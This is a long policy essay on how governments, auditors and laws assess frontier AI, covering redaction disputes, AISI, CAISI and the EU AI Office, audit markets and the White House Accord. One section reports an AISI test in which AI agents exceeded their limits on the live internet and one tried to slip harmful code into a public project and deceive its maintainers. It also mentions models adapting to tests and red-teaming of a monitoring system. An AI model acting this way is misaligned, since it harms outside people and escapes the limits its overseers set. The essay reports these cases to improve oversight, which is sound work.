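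A hypothetical example shows how much fear of coming forward could matter. Suppose 30 of a company's 3,000 employees know about a serious problem. An assessor who interviews 15 employees at random has about a 14% chance of meeting any of them. Good assessors choose better than random, but they can't know whom to ask about a problem they haven't heard of, so they rely on people coming forward. If each of the 30 independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the assessor has a 96% chance of hearing about the problem. If fear reduces each person's chance to 1%, the assessor's chance falls to 26%.

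OpenAI still allowed METR to do technical testing, which is different from letting employees volunteer bad news. A METR employee and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found a number of new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results on 22 October.

A written rule about what employees may tell an assessor would protect both employees and the company. Employees would know what they could disclose, and a company that fired somebody for a real leak could cite the rule. Employees also need a way to reach assessors without their managers finding out. This may be difficult with embedded evaluators if they use the company's computers and sit in its offices, where the company may be able to see whom they talk to.

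### Who should see the evidence?

Developers give three main reasons for secrecy, and they don't all justify the same amount of it.

Security is the most straightforward reason to limit access and publication. A detailed description of how a monitor fails would help somebody evade it, so it makes sense to delay publication at least until the company has fixed the fault. Assessors can also leak information. In March 2026 attackers stole METR's key for accessing public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A developer could reasonably ask to see such improvements before handing over its training records.

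Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to limit assessors' access from the public's point of view, and financial auditors routinely see such secrets. But a company that couldn't protect its trade secrets would have little incentive to give assessors access.

The third reason, which Anthropic gave for its redactions in METR's assessment, is that publication could speed up rivals. If METR's findings are worrying because AI development is accelerating, publishing ways to accelerate it further would make things worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Redactions that slow rivals' research may also slow their safety work, because, as Cotra points out, companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from what they publish.

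Anthropic has already had to defend these reasons to a legislator. On 27 November Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked the company for METR's unredacted report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne replied the same day that he recognised the case against publication, but argued that it didn't prevent Anthropic from showing the report to his committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

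Byrne's argument is stronger, because White's reasons are for keeping the report from rivals, and a parliamentary committee is not a rival. A committee might leak the report, and its members may not be able to judge ambiguous data about AI training, but there are ways to manage both problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few people read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, and giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz supports subpoenaing the full report for the US Congress, though he would rather have a redacted assessment than none.

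Anthropic could also let a second group of experts, chosen by someone else, read the redacted evidence and state publicly whether they agree with METR. A yes or no would reveal almost nothing to rivals, but it would show the public whether METR's conclusion depends on who interprets the evidence, which is the main thing the redactions now prevent anyone from checking.

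## What a government needs in order to judge AI systems itself

If Anthropic gave Byrne's committee the unredacted METR report, the committee would still have to interpret it. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine some of the evidence, and few members of parliament have trained an AI model. To reach its own judgement, a government needs institutional capacity, meaning the legal powers, skilled staff, facilities, money and procedures that let a public body assess AI systems and act on what it finds.

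### The parts of institutional capacity

To judge AI systems itself, a government needs six things besides money: the power to obtain information, technical staff, computing and secure test facilities, knowledge of each field where the systems are used, procedures for interpreting results, and the authority to act.

Without the power to obtain information, a public body sees only what developers choose to show it. If developers submit only the models they expect to do well, the body could publish many accurate, favourable reports and learn nothing about the models that most needed testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable models for the British government, relies on voluntary access. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that when a developer refuses to let AISI test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.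 Anthropic's refusal in September became public anyway, but future refusals might not.

A public body also needs technical staff who can tell what is missing from the information it gets. A regulator with the right to see a developer's training records, but no staff who have trained a model, might not know which files to examine and would probably end up asking the developer. Powell and Oswald found government bodies in a similar position in national security.

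If a government has nowhere to run its tests, it has to run them on the developer's computers, where the developer may be able to see the questions and prepare its next model for them. Tests of dangerous abilities also need secure facilities, because a model that can break into a simulated network may be able to break into a real one. A government without such facilities has to skip the most important tests or run them unsafely.

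Designing a test that measures something that matters requires knowledge of the field where the AI system will be used. An expert on neural networks can find out how often the benefits assistant contradicts itself, but probably can't say whether a claimant's brother counts as a lodger. AISI had a similar problem when it set out to build a realistic company network for testing models' hacking skills. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI brought in SpecterOps, a security company, and had the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) review the design.

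Procedures for interpreting results settle in advance what a result means and who has to respond to it. Without them, people will argue over whether a result is bad after it arrives. In December 2026 AISI said its tests supported OpenAI's rating of two models as "Critical" for cyber security. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that this is the top tier of OpenAI's own safety framework. A government that uses a company's threshold can confirm that the company applied it correctly, but has no basis for judging whether it is strict enough.

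A government body that has no authority to act can do little about a dangerous model except publish what it finds. OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the institute ran its tests between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI published its safety documentation on 17 November, and AISI published its results on 1 December. OpenAI says it launched the model with tighter safeguards on hacking, so the process may well have worked. But OpenAI set the timetable, and it could have released the model whatever AISI found.

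Weakness in one part undermines the rest. If each of the six parts works properly in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all six work in only about 26% of cases (0.8⁶). Perfecting one part, for example by hiring the best technical staff, raises the figure to only about 33%.

### The benefits agency and its regulator

The benefits agency doesn't need a national institute's laboratory to judge its assistant. Suppose a regulator above the agency oversees how all public bodies use AI. The agency and the regulator need different things under each heading.

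| Part of capacity | What the agency needs | What the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Power to obtain information | A contract that lets it read the contractor's logs and requires notice of model changes | A legal right to records, because it has no contract with the contractor or the developer |
| Technical staff | One or two people who can design a fair sample and read a test report critically | A team that can repeat an agency's tests and notice what it left out |
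| Computing and facilities | A copy of the assistant that staff can question without touching real files | Secure machines for claimants' data, and a specialist institute to turn to about the underlying model |
| Knowledge of the field | Officials who know the housing and disability rules, whom it already employs | Experts it can borrow for benefits, schools, policing and so on |
| Procedures for interpretation | An error rate, agreed before launch, at which it withdraws the assistant | Common thresholds, so that agencies with the same error rate get the same treatment |
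| Authority to act | A switch to turn the assistant off | Power to order any public body to stop using a system |

The agency's officials are good judges of the assistant's answers, and the agency can switch the assistant off at short notice. But the agency knows least about the underlying model and can't make the developer fix it. If the agency lacks staff who can understand a test report, the contractor will in effect assess its own work.

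The regulator knows less about housing benefit, but it can compare reports from different agencies. Suppose a flaw in a widely used model causes one odd complaint a month at each of 40 agencies. Each agency will reasonably treat its complaint as a one-off, while a regulator that collects all 40 can see a pattern. This works only if agencies have to report such complaints and somebody at the regulator knows which agencies use the same model.

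### The British, American and European bodies

British ministers created AISI in 2023 without legislation. As of early 2026, it could not compel a developer to disclose anything, change a model or delay a release, according to Rost. Developers still often give it unusually deep access, including to unreleased models and versions with safeguards switched off. It also has more money than most such bodies. The government gave the taskforce that became AISI £100 million in 2023, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 budget added £120 million ($161 million), and £100 million for a separate laboratory on AI and biological threats. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend more than ten times AISI's new funding on evaluating Anthropic's models.

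The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal government's measurement agency, and also works with developers by voluntary agreement. It began on a much smaller scale, with Congress allowing its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. A later administration would find it harder to close or redirect a centre established in law. The centre's technical task is also getting harder. Constantin's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026) reports that models were already outgrowing the tests of their hacking skills in July, weeks before a US deadline of 1 August for new testing standards.

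Voluntary access matters less for models that anyone can buy or download. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking abilities of a Chinese model, Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The assessment also suggests that the two governments still cooperate, although Rost had written in April that the US had withdrawn from joint testing commitments.

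The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position of the three. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and, if necessary, order them off the market. The Act scheduled enforcement to begin in August 2026. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts. National authorities are responsible for much of the Act's remaining enforcement, but Rost reports that 14 of the 27 member states had designated none by the deadline.

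The British body has access and facilities but little authority, while the European one has authority but needs to recruit enough people to use it. The budget and staff figures come from different years and cover different things, so they allow only a rough comparison of size.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has powers and knowledge that the three newer bodies have only in part. Manufacturers have to give it evidence before they can sell a device, its reviewers know medicine, and it can recall a device that turns out to be unsafe. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, 76% of them in radiology. Most are narrow programs whose performance its reviewers can still assess. Rost found no authorised device based on generative AI, the kind of AI behind the benefits assistant. The FDA has less control after authorisation, when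 it relies heavily on manufacturers to report problems. Job cuts have also reduced its workforce by about 15%, so each remaining employee has roughly 18% more work even if manufacturers submit no more devices than before.

### Countries with no such body

Many governments have no specialist body, but they can use the work of those that do. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and in June 2026 it released more of the software behind its evaluations. A few capable engineers could use these tools to test any model on the market. AISI has also agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart and to collaborate with Germany.

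Governments that share tests would still have to supply the local knowledge. One of AISI's public benchmarks tests, in five languages, whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. A country whose language isn't among them has to write its own version, and no foreign institute will write questions about its housing law. Widely shared tests are also more likely to end up in models' training data.

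A small state probably can't make a foreign developer hand over an unreleased model, but it can control what its own public bodies buy. A sensible minimum, which doesn't depend on a developer's cooperation, might be a few people who can run and adapt other countries' tests, and a legal power to stop a ministry or agency from using a system that fails those tests.

### A test that reached real people

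In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven AI models. In ten of the runs, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The other five models had 44 runs between them and took none.

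In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. One of them spotted the code and rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. AISI's isolation held, in that no agent tried to break into the institute's other systems, but it did not protect anyone outside the institute.

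The model behaved this way in nine of 43 runs (21%), but that rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to exceed its limits to solve the exercise. In other runs, it had everything it needed and exceeded its limits anyway. AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

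The episode showed that a government's test facility can cause the kind of harm it exists to prevent. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security team noticed it only on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. They could have acted days earlier if AISI had monitored the exercise in real time. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough, so its case for the facility's safety was out of date.

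AISI says staff must now justify internet access for an evaluation instead of getting it by default. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens, and checks that the models can solve each task by the intended route. It is also searching past tests for similar behaviour, and planned to have METR review the incident independently. Some of these changes may make the tests less realistic. An agent that can't download tools may look weaker than it would be in the hands of a criminal, so AISI has to balance the safety of its tests against their accuracy.

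### After the hardest test

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it had no planted weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, the first time AISI used the simulation, the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run (11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

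Thesis9 describes several limits of the test. The models ran without their usual safeguards. The network had automated defences but no security staff to respond to an attack, and it was smaller than most real ones. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so the result is weaker evidence of whether they could get in from outside. This was AISI's second configuration error in an important test in five months. A government needs somebody to check its own test set-ups, preferably before the first run, just as it asks developers to check their safeguards.

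Zero Energy is now saturated, so it can't show that the best models are too weak to be dangerous, but a regulator can still learn a lot from it.

Models with perfect scores still differ in time and cost. According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At those prices, $10,000 would pay for about 23 runs with the older model and 59 with the newer one. Speed also affects how much a regulator can test. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, and a single run at the older model's pace would have taken nearly half that time.

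Establishing reliability takes more runs. After twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate could still be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to an attacker who can try again, but it matters more if one failed attempt would alert the defenders.

The regulator can also make the conditions harder, one at a time. AISI plans to test separately whether models can get in from outside and what they can do once inside. Another obvious step would be to add live defenders. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that older, simpler tests represented defensive monitoring poorly. Zero Energy only partly corrected this. There is some reason to expect that defenders would make a difference, because in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the private evaluator Irregular, the model scored 100% on two groups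 of hacking challenges but only 52% on a group about evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

Safeguards become more important once a model is known to have a dangerous ability. The regulator can switch them back on, ask experts to get past them, and record how long the experts take. It can repeat this for each new version, even one that is no more capable than the last.

Finally, Zero Energy still separates weaker models from stronger ones, and AISI plans to use it on other developers' models. The most important result may be when a freely downloadable model first passes. From then on, people who can remove the safeguards themselves will have access to the ability. If the regulator tests each new downloadable model, hospitals and power companies may get some warning before then.

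### Can good design make up for technical difficulty?

AISI's troubles might be normal for a new institution, or they might mean that no institution can keep up with the most capable models. Rost's comparison of six ways of governing technology, published in April 2026, suggests that good institutional design compensates for technical difficulty, but only up to a point.

The comparison asks the same six questions about each arrangement:

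- legitimacy: do the people bound by its decisions get reasons they could reasonably accept?
- accountability: does somebody have to explain their conduct to an independent body that can impose consequences?
- corrigibility: can an outsider correct or stop the system?
- non-domination: can the people affected challenge decisions?
- subsidiarity: does authority sit at the lowest level that can use it effectively?
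- resilience: does the arrangement keep working when part of it fails?

Rost orders the arrangements by how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers, starting with the simple statistical tools that American courts use in sentencing. Rost includes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, only as an analogy, because people often propose it as a model for AI.

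| Dimension | Sentencing tools | FDA | EU AI Act | IAEA | AISI | Developers' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
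| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The FDA has only one "strained" rating and the sentencing courts have three, although the FDA oversees more sophisticated systems. This supports the suggestion that design can compensate for difficulty. The four weak ratings for AISI and the six for voluntary commitments suggest that it can do so only up to a point.

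Those ratings are poor evidence of a technical limit. AISI's corrigibility is rated "failing" because it can't compel anyone to do anything. Its other three weak ratings rest largely on the lack of legislation behind it, developers' freedom to stop cooperating, and ministers' freedom to change its remit. None of these problems comes from the models' abilities, and Parliament could fix most of them with one act. Rost acknowledges that the sample can't separate the effects of weak institutions from those of capable AI, and that without the voluntary commitments it wouldn't support even a hypothesis about how strain rises with capability. In addition, one person both devised the framework and gave all the ratings.

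Rost's two better arguments for a limit don't depend on the ratings. The first is a comparison with the IAEA, whose inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being cleverer than the engineers they inspect. Nobody can count an AI model's abilities this way, and a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. The second argument is that models can recognise tests and adapt to them. Rost treats both claims as established, although the evidence that models adapt is weaker.

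Several good oversight methods are less effective if a model adapts to tests. A predetermined change control plan, the FDA's method for approving future changes to a device in advance, works less well if the system can appear to stay within the agreed limits while exceeding them. Free test software such as Inspect is less useful if models learn to recognise it. Giving the regulator more documents may not help either, because the developer may not know how the model will behave outside a test.

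The two episodes at AISI fit this picture fairly well. Better network controls and monitoring could have prevented most of what happened in July, so that was a failure of design. The December episode is harder to classify. More money would let AISI build several ranges at once and run out of difficult tests less quickly, but no amount of money would let an institute use a test that a model has passed to show that the model is harmless.

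A government can still act when it can't settle the technical question. Rost points out that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding how it works inside. The law can also determine who bears the consequences while nobody knows whether a system is safe. A manufacturer can't sell a medical device until the FDA is satisfied, so doubt delays the product, and patients may wait longer for something useful. AISI can't delay a release, so when it is unsure about a system, the public bears the risk.

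### Hiring experts or buying their advice

A government can employ its own AI experts or pay outside firms for their work. AISI does both. Its staff run the evaluations, and SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building its simulated networks.

Buying in expertise saves a government money mainly on skills it rarely needs. The usual argument for buying is that AI developers offer experienced researchers far more than civil service pay scales allow, so a government may struggle to recruit them. But consulting firms compete for the same people, and their fees have to cover the same salaries plus a profit. To use invented figures, a specialist who charges £2,000 a day is cheaper than an employee who costs £150,000 a year if the government needs fewer than 75 days of work a year.

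Staff who leave for industry take their knowledge with them. Suppose new evaluators need six months to become fully useful. A quarter of the team is then still learning at any time if evaluators stay for two years on average, compared with a tenth if they stay for five. Higher pay can help keep them, as can interesting work with early access to unreleased models, which gives governments a practical reason to secure that access. Hiring from developers also helps, because people who have worked at one know where to look for problems. Waiting periods between jobs reduce conflicts of interest but may put good candidates off.

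Capture, where an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees, threatens both arrangements. A civil servant who hopes to work for OpenAI may judge it too leniently. A contractor may already have AI developers as customers. SpecterOps, for example, advertises its ranges both for assessing safety and for benchmarking performance. Selling to both sides is not improper, but a developer that bought a range resembling the government's could use it to prepare its models for the government's tests. The government can forbid this in the contract if its staff anticipate the problem.

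Employees are usually faster in an emergency. When the alarm went off at AISI in July, the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, without having to check whether a contract covered the work. Contractors can be faster at building things, since a government that needs three new test networks by spring probably can't recruit three teams in time.

The strongest reason to keep some expertise inside government is that outside experts disagree. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI found that the same model broke into its hardened network in all 11 completed runs. The findings may be compatible, because the targets differed and an error in AISI's set-up gave the model a head start. But a minister who had read only Irregular's report would have been less worried than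 one who had read only AISI's. The minister needs staff who know enough to ask both teams what they meant by "hardened".

A government could reasonably employ the people who choose the questions, interpret the answers and advise on what to do, and buy construction work and rare specialist skills. The benefits agency can do the same on a much smaller scale. It can pay a consultant to test the assistant, but it should employ at least one person who could tell if the consultant's report was wrong.

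## Who checks the assessors, and what the law requires

The benefits agency can hire someone to judge its consultant's report. A claimant who sees a mark of approval on the assistant can't judge the mark herself, so she depends on someone else having checked the consultant.

Many industries handle this with layers of checks. A manufacturer tests its own product, a private certifier examines the manufacturer's work, and an accreditation body examines the certifier. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent and independent. In Britain, the government has appointed a single body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, to grant it. Examining certifiers takes fairly little work, since accreditors can sample their files without retesting every product. But the people at each level know less about the product than the people below them. If no certifier can reliably test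 an AI model, accreditation will mostly show that certifiers keep good records.

### Three ways to divide the work

Companies can invite auditors voluntarily, the law can require them to use private auditors whom the state licenses and supervises, or the state can send its own examiners.

Voluntary audits can start quickly. METR's staff were using Anthropic's internal tools within weeks of Amodei's promise to let evaluators in, faster than any legislature could have acted. A company may also be more open with an evaluator it invited than with an inspector who can fine it. But the company chooses the evaluator and the questions, and can end the audit. Companies with the most to hide are the least likely to invite evaluators, so favourable voluntary reports are weak evidence about companies that haven't been audited.

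Under licensing, the state decides who may audit and against what criteria, and it can withdraw licences. The auditors can pay market salaries, which helps a government that can't recruit enough experts itself. The government still needs some experts of its own to judge which licences to withdraw. The small number of clients is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. If three licensed firms shared five equal clients, losing one would cost the average firm 60% of its income from this work, which would give firms a strong reason to avoid disputes with their clients.

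The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Government examiners don't depend on developers' fees, and they can use classified intelligence about weapons that a private firm may not be allowed to see. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes putting examiners inside AI companies, as American regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. The Pentagon likewise stations staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being made.

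The quality of state examination depends on the examiners' resources. The Institute for Security and Technology analysed a plan for compulsory tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, in which a developer could release its model if the centre missed a deadline. An understaffed centre would then delay releases without checking much. Governments also have mixed motives, since they buy AI for their armies and want their own companies to beat foreign ones. A minister can tell a public examiner not to look into a problem, much as a client can dismiss a private auditor.

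The best choice of assessor depends partly on how many systems need checking. A state could plausibly examine five developers itself, but not every chatbot in every housing office. Private auditors checking those chatbots would have thousands of possible clients, so they would have less reason to fear losing one.

### What an audit market needs

Auditors need standards to audit against. One is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for AI management systems, which covers a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling risk. Accredited firms can already certify companies against it, and in January 2025 Anthropic announced that the audit firm Schellman had certified its system. Four months later, Anthropic's biological weapons filters stopped running on its contractor chats. The certificate may still have been accurate, since a company can have a process for managing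 risk while a particular filter is off. For the same reason, it would have been a mistake to read the certificate as a verdict on the safety of Anthropic's models.

The market also needs qualified people. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither skill alone qualifies someone to assess everything. People with both skills are scarce and change jobs often. Eighteen people wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, and six of them had changed jobs by the time it came out. One had gone to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the state office that receives companies' incident reports under that law. These moves are not improper, and a rule barring auditors from any past connection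 with developers would exclude a good part of the field.

Liability gives auditors a limited reason to be careful. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors generally owe no duty of care to individual investors who rely on the accounts. Someone harmed by a badly audited AI assistant might face a similar obstacle. Even if victims could sue, a firm with $20 million in assets can't pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so liability gives it little more reason to prevent one than to prevent $20 million of damage. Heavier liability could also drive careful firms out of the market, or lead them to write reports so vague that they can't be proved wrong. The threat of losing a licence avoids some of these problems, because a regulator can act on bad work before anyone is hurt.

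Payment may matter most, and there is experimental evidence on it. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this for a random group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

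A government could do the same for AI by charging developers a levy and assigning their auditors. But repeat measurements were an important part of the Indian scheme, and a second inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney. Two evaluators who disagree about whether a model is misaligned can't settle it with a repeat measurement. The scheme would work better for questions with checkable answers, such as whether a safeguard is running.

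### Britain's attempt to build a market

In December 2021 the CDEI set six priorities and hoped that Britain would have a thriving assurance ecosystem within five years. The government's September 2025 roadmap shows how far that ecosystem had developed after almost four years.

| CDEI priority, 2021 | What followed | What was still missing in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Create demand for assurance | Government guides, including the introduction of 2024 | Wide understanding among buyers of what assurance offers |
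| Build a competitive market | 524 firms, by the government's 2024 count | A reliable way to tell good assessors from bad ones |
| Develop standards | The AI Standards Hub, opened in 2022 to help organisations use and shape standards | Mature technical standards for systems and for assessors |
| Build an accountable profession | Plans | An agreed code of ethics and a skills framework |
| Set regulatory requirements that assessors can check | Five broad principles for existing regulators, in a white paper of 2023 | General requirements in law |
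| Link industry with researchers | A public collection of assurance techniques; AISI and its free testing software | Dependable access to companies' information |

Britain has therefore produced plenty of guidance and a good number of firms, but much less that would let a buyer trust those firms. The 524 firms employed about 12,600 people and added about £1 billion a year to the economy, which the government thought could grow to £6.5 billion by 2035. Only 84 of them, about one in six, specialised in AI assurance, and probably far fewer could test a frontier model. The number of firms shows that companies are willing to sell assurance, but it doesn't measure the quality of their work.

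The 2025 roadmap considered three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. The government chose to start with professionals because the other two need technical standards that don't exist yet. It planned to bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, followed by a skills framework and guidance on what information assessors should receive. It also promised an £11 million innovation fund.

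The argument for making assessors members of a profession is that they would then risk losing more than a client. An accountant who signs false accounts can be expelled from the profession, which gives her a reason to refuse and an argument to use with her boss. A voluntary code gives assessors much less of either if nobody can be expelled for breaking it.

Acting too early is also risky. An exam written in 2024 might have tested candidates on benchmarks that are now useless. Formal qualifications could exclude the academics, hackers and claimants' charities who often find faults that professionals miss. Hardly anyone has all the skills needed to test a neural network, read a contract and judge whether a housing rule is up to date. Separate registers for separate skills would make more sense than a single title of "AI auditor", provided that unregistered people could still publish criticism.

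### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
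2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Accountants would recognise this structure, which covers both whether a safeguard is well designed and whether it is switched on. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

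The accord included no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists those dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How far the team is independent of the people who build the models |
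| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and when the work must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon all the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How demanding the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping the accord | Whether anyone outside the company learns the result |

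The last commitment is worded more weakly than the rest, since the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines are also in an odd order. Each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. A company might sensibly ask the auditor to help write the standards, but the auditor would then be judging controls it had helped design, which is one of Desai's examples of a conflict of interest.

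Desai mainly objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and outside review of the assessors' work. In the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another professional auditor also calls for rules, arguing that they would protect careful auditors from being undercut.

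Both writers work in the industry that would benefit. Schellman sells accredited assurance, so a rule that favoured accredited firms would bring it customers and keep out some cheaper rivals. Anthropic has already been one of its clients. But the omissions are real, and groups that don't sell audits have also asked for more. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that audits must be compulsory and independent, and that the government should set the standards. The industry's interest is a better reason to examine which qualifications the rules require than to have no rules.

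### What laws and bills would change

California, New York and Illinois all regulate frontier developers, but only Illinois requires an outside audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California relies on published reports, incident reports and fines, as Brookings explains in *What is California's AI safety law*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The fullest account of the FRONTIER Act is the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of its sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan. It describes the July version of the bill, which she has since revised.

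| Rules | Who assesses | What they can examine | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | The developer; the European Commission can also evaluate | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model, including source code | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
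| California | The developer | The state gets published reports and reports of serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the law, and the internal controls meant to ensure it | A published report with redactions; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
| FRONTIER bill (July version) | For the largest developers, a private verifier with a government licence | Unredacted records, at any time | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day; an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
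| MONITOR bill | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models, before release | The government can refuse approval, without which the developer can't release the model |
| SAFE AI draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Models, before the company uses or releases them | The Commerce Secretary can block release |

The EU's rules still begin with the developer's own evaluation, though they look the strictest on paper. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply. Signatories commit to using independent external evaluators. The main exceptions are when the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, and when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The shortage of assessors can therefore exempt a developer from external evaluation. Signing is voluntary,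 and Meta refused, but the AI Act still binds it.

The EU Act also covers many ordinary uses of AI. If the benefits agency were in an EU country and its assistant judged who was eligible, the Act would class the system as high-risk. Even then, the provider would normally assess its own compliance. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The American rules would do even less for a claimant, because they concern catastrophic risks. In Illinois, for example, that means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

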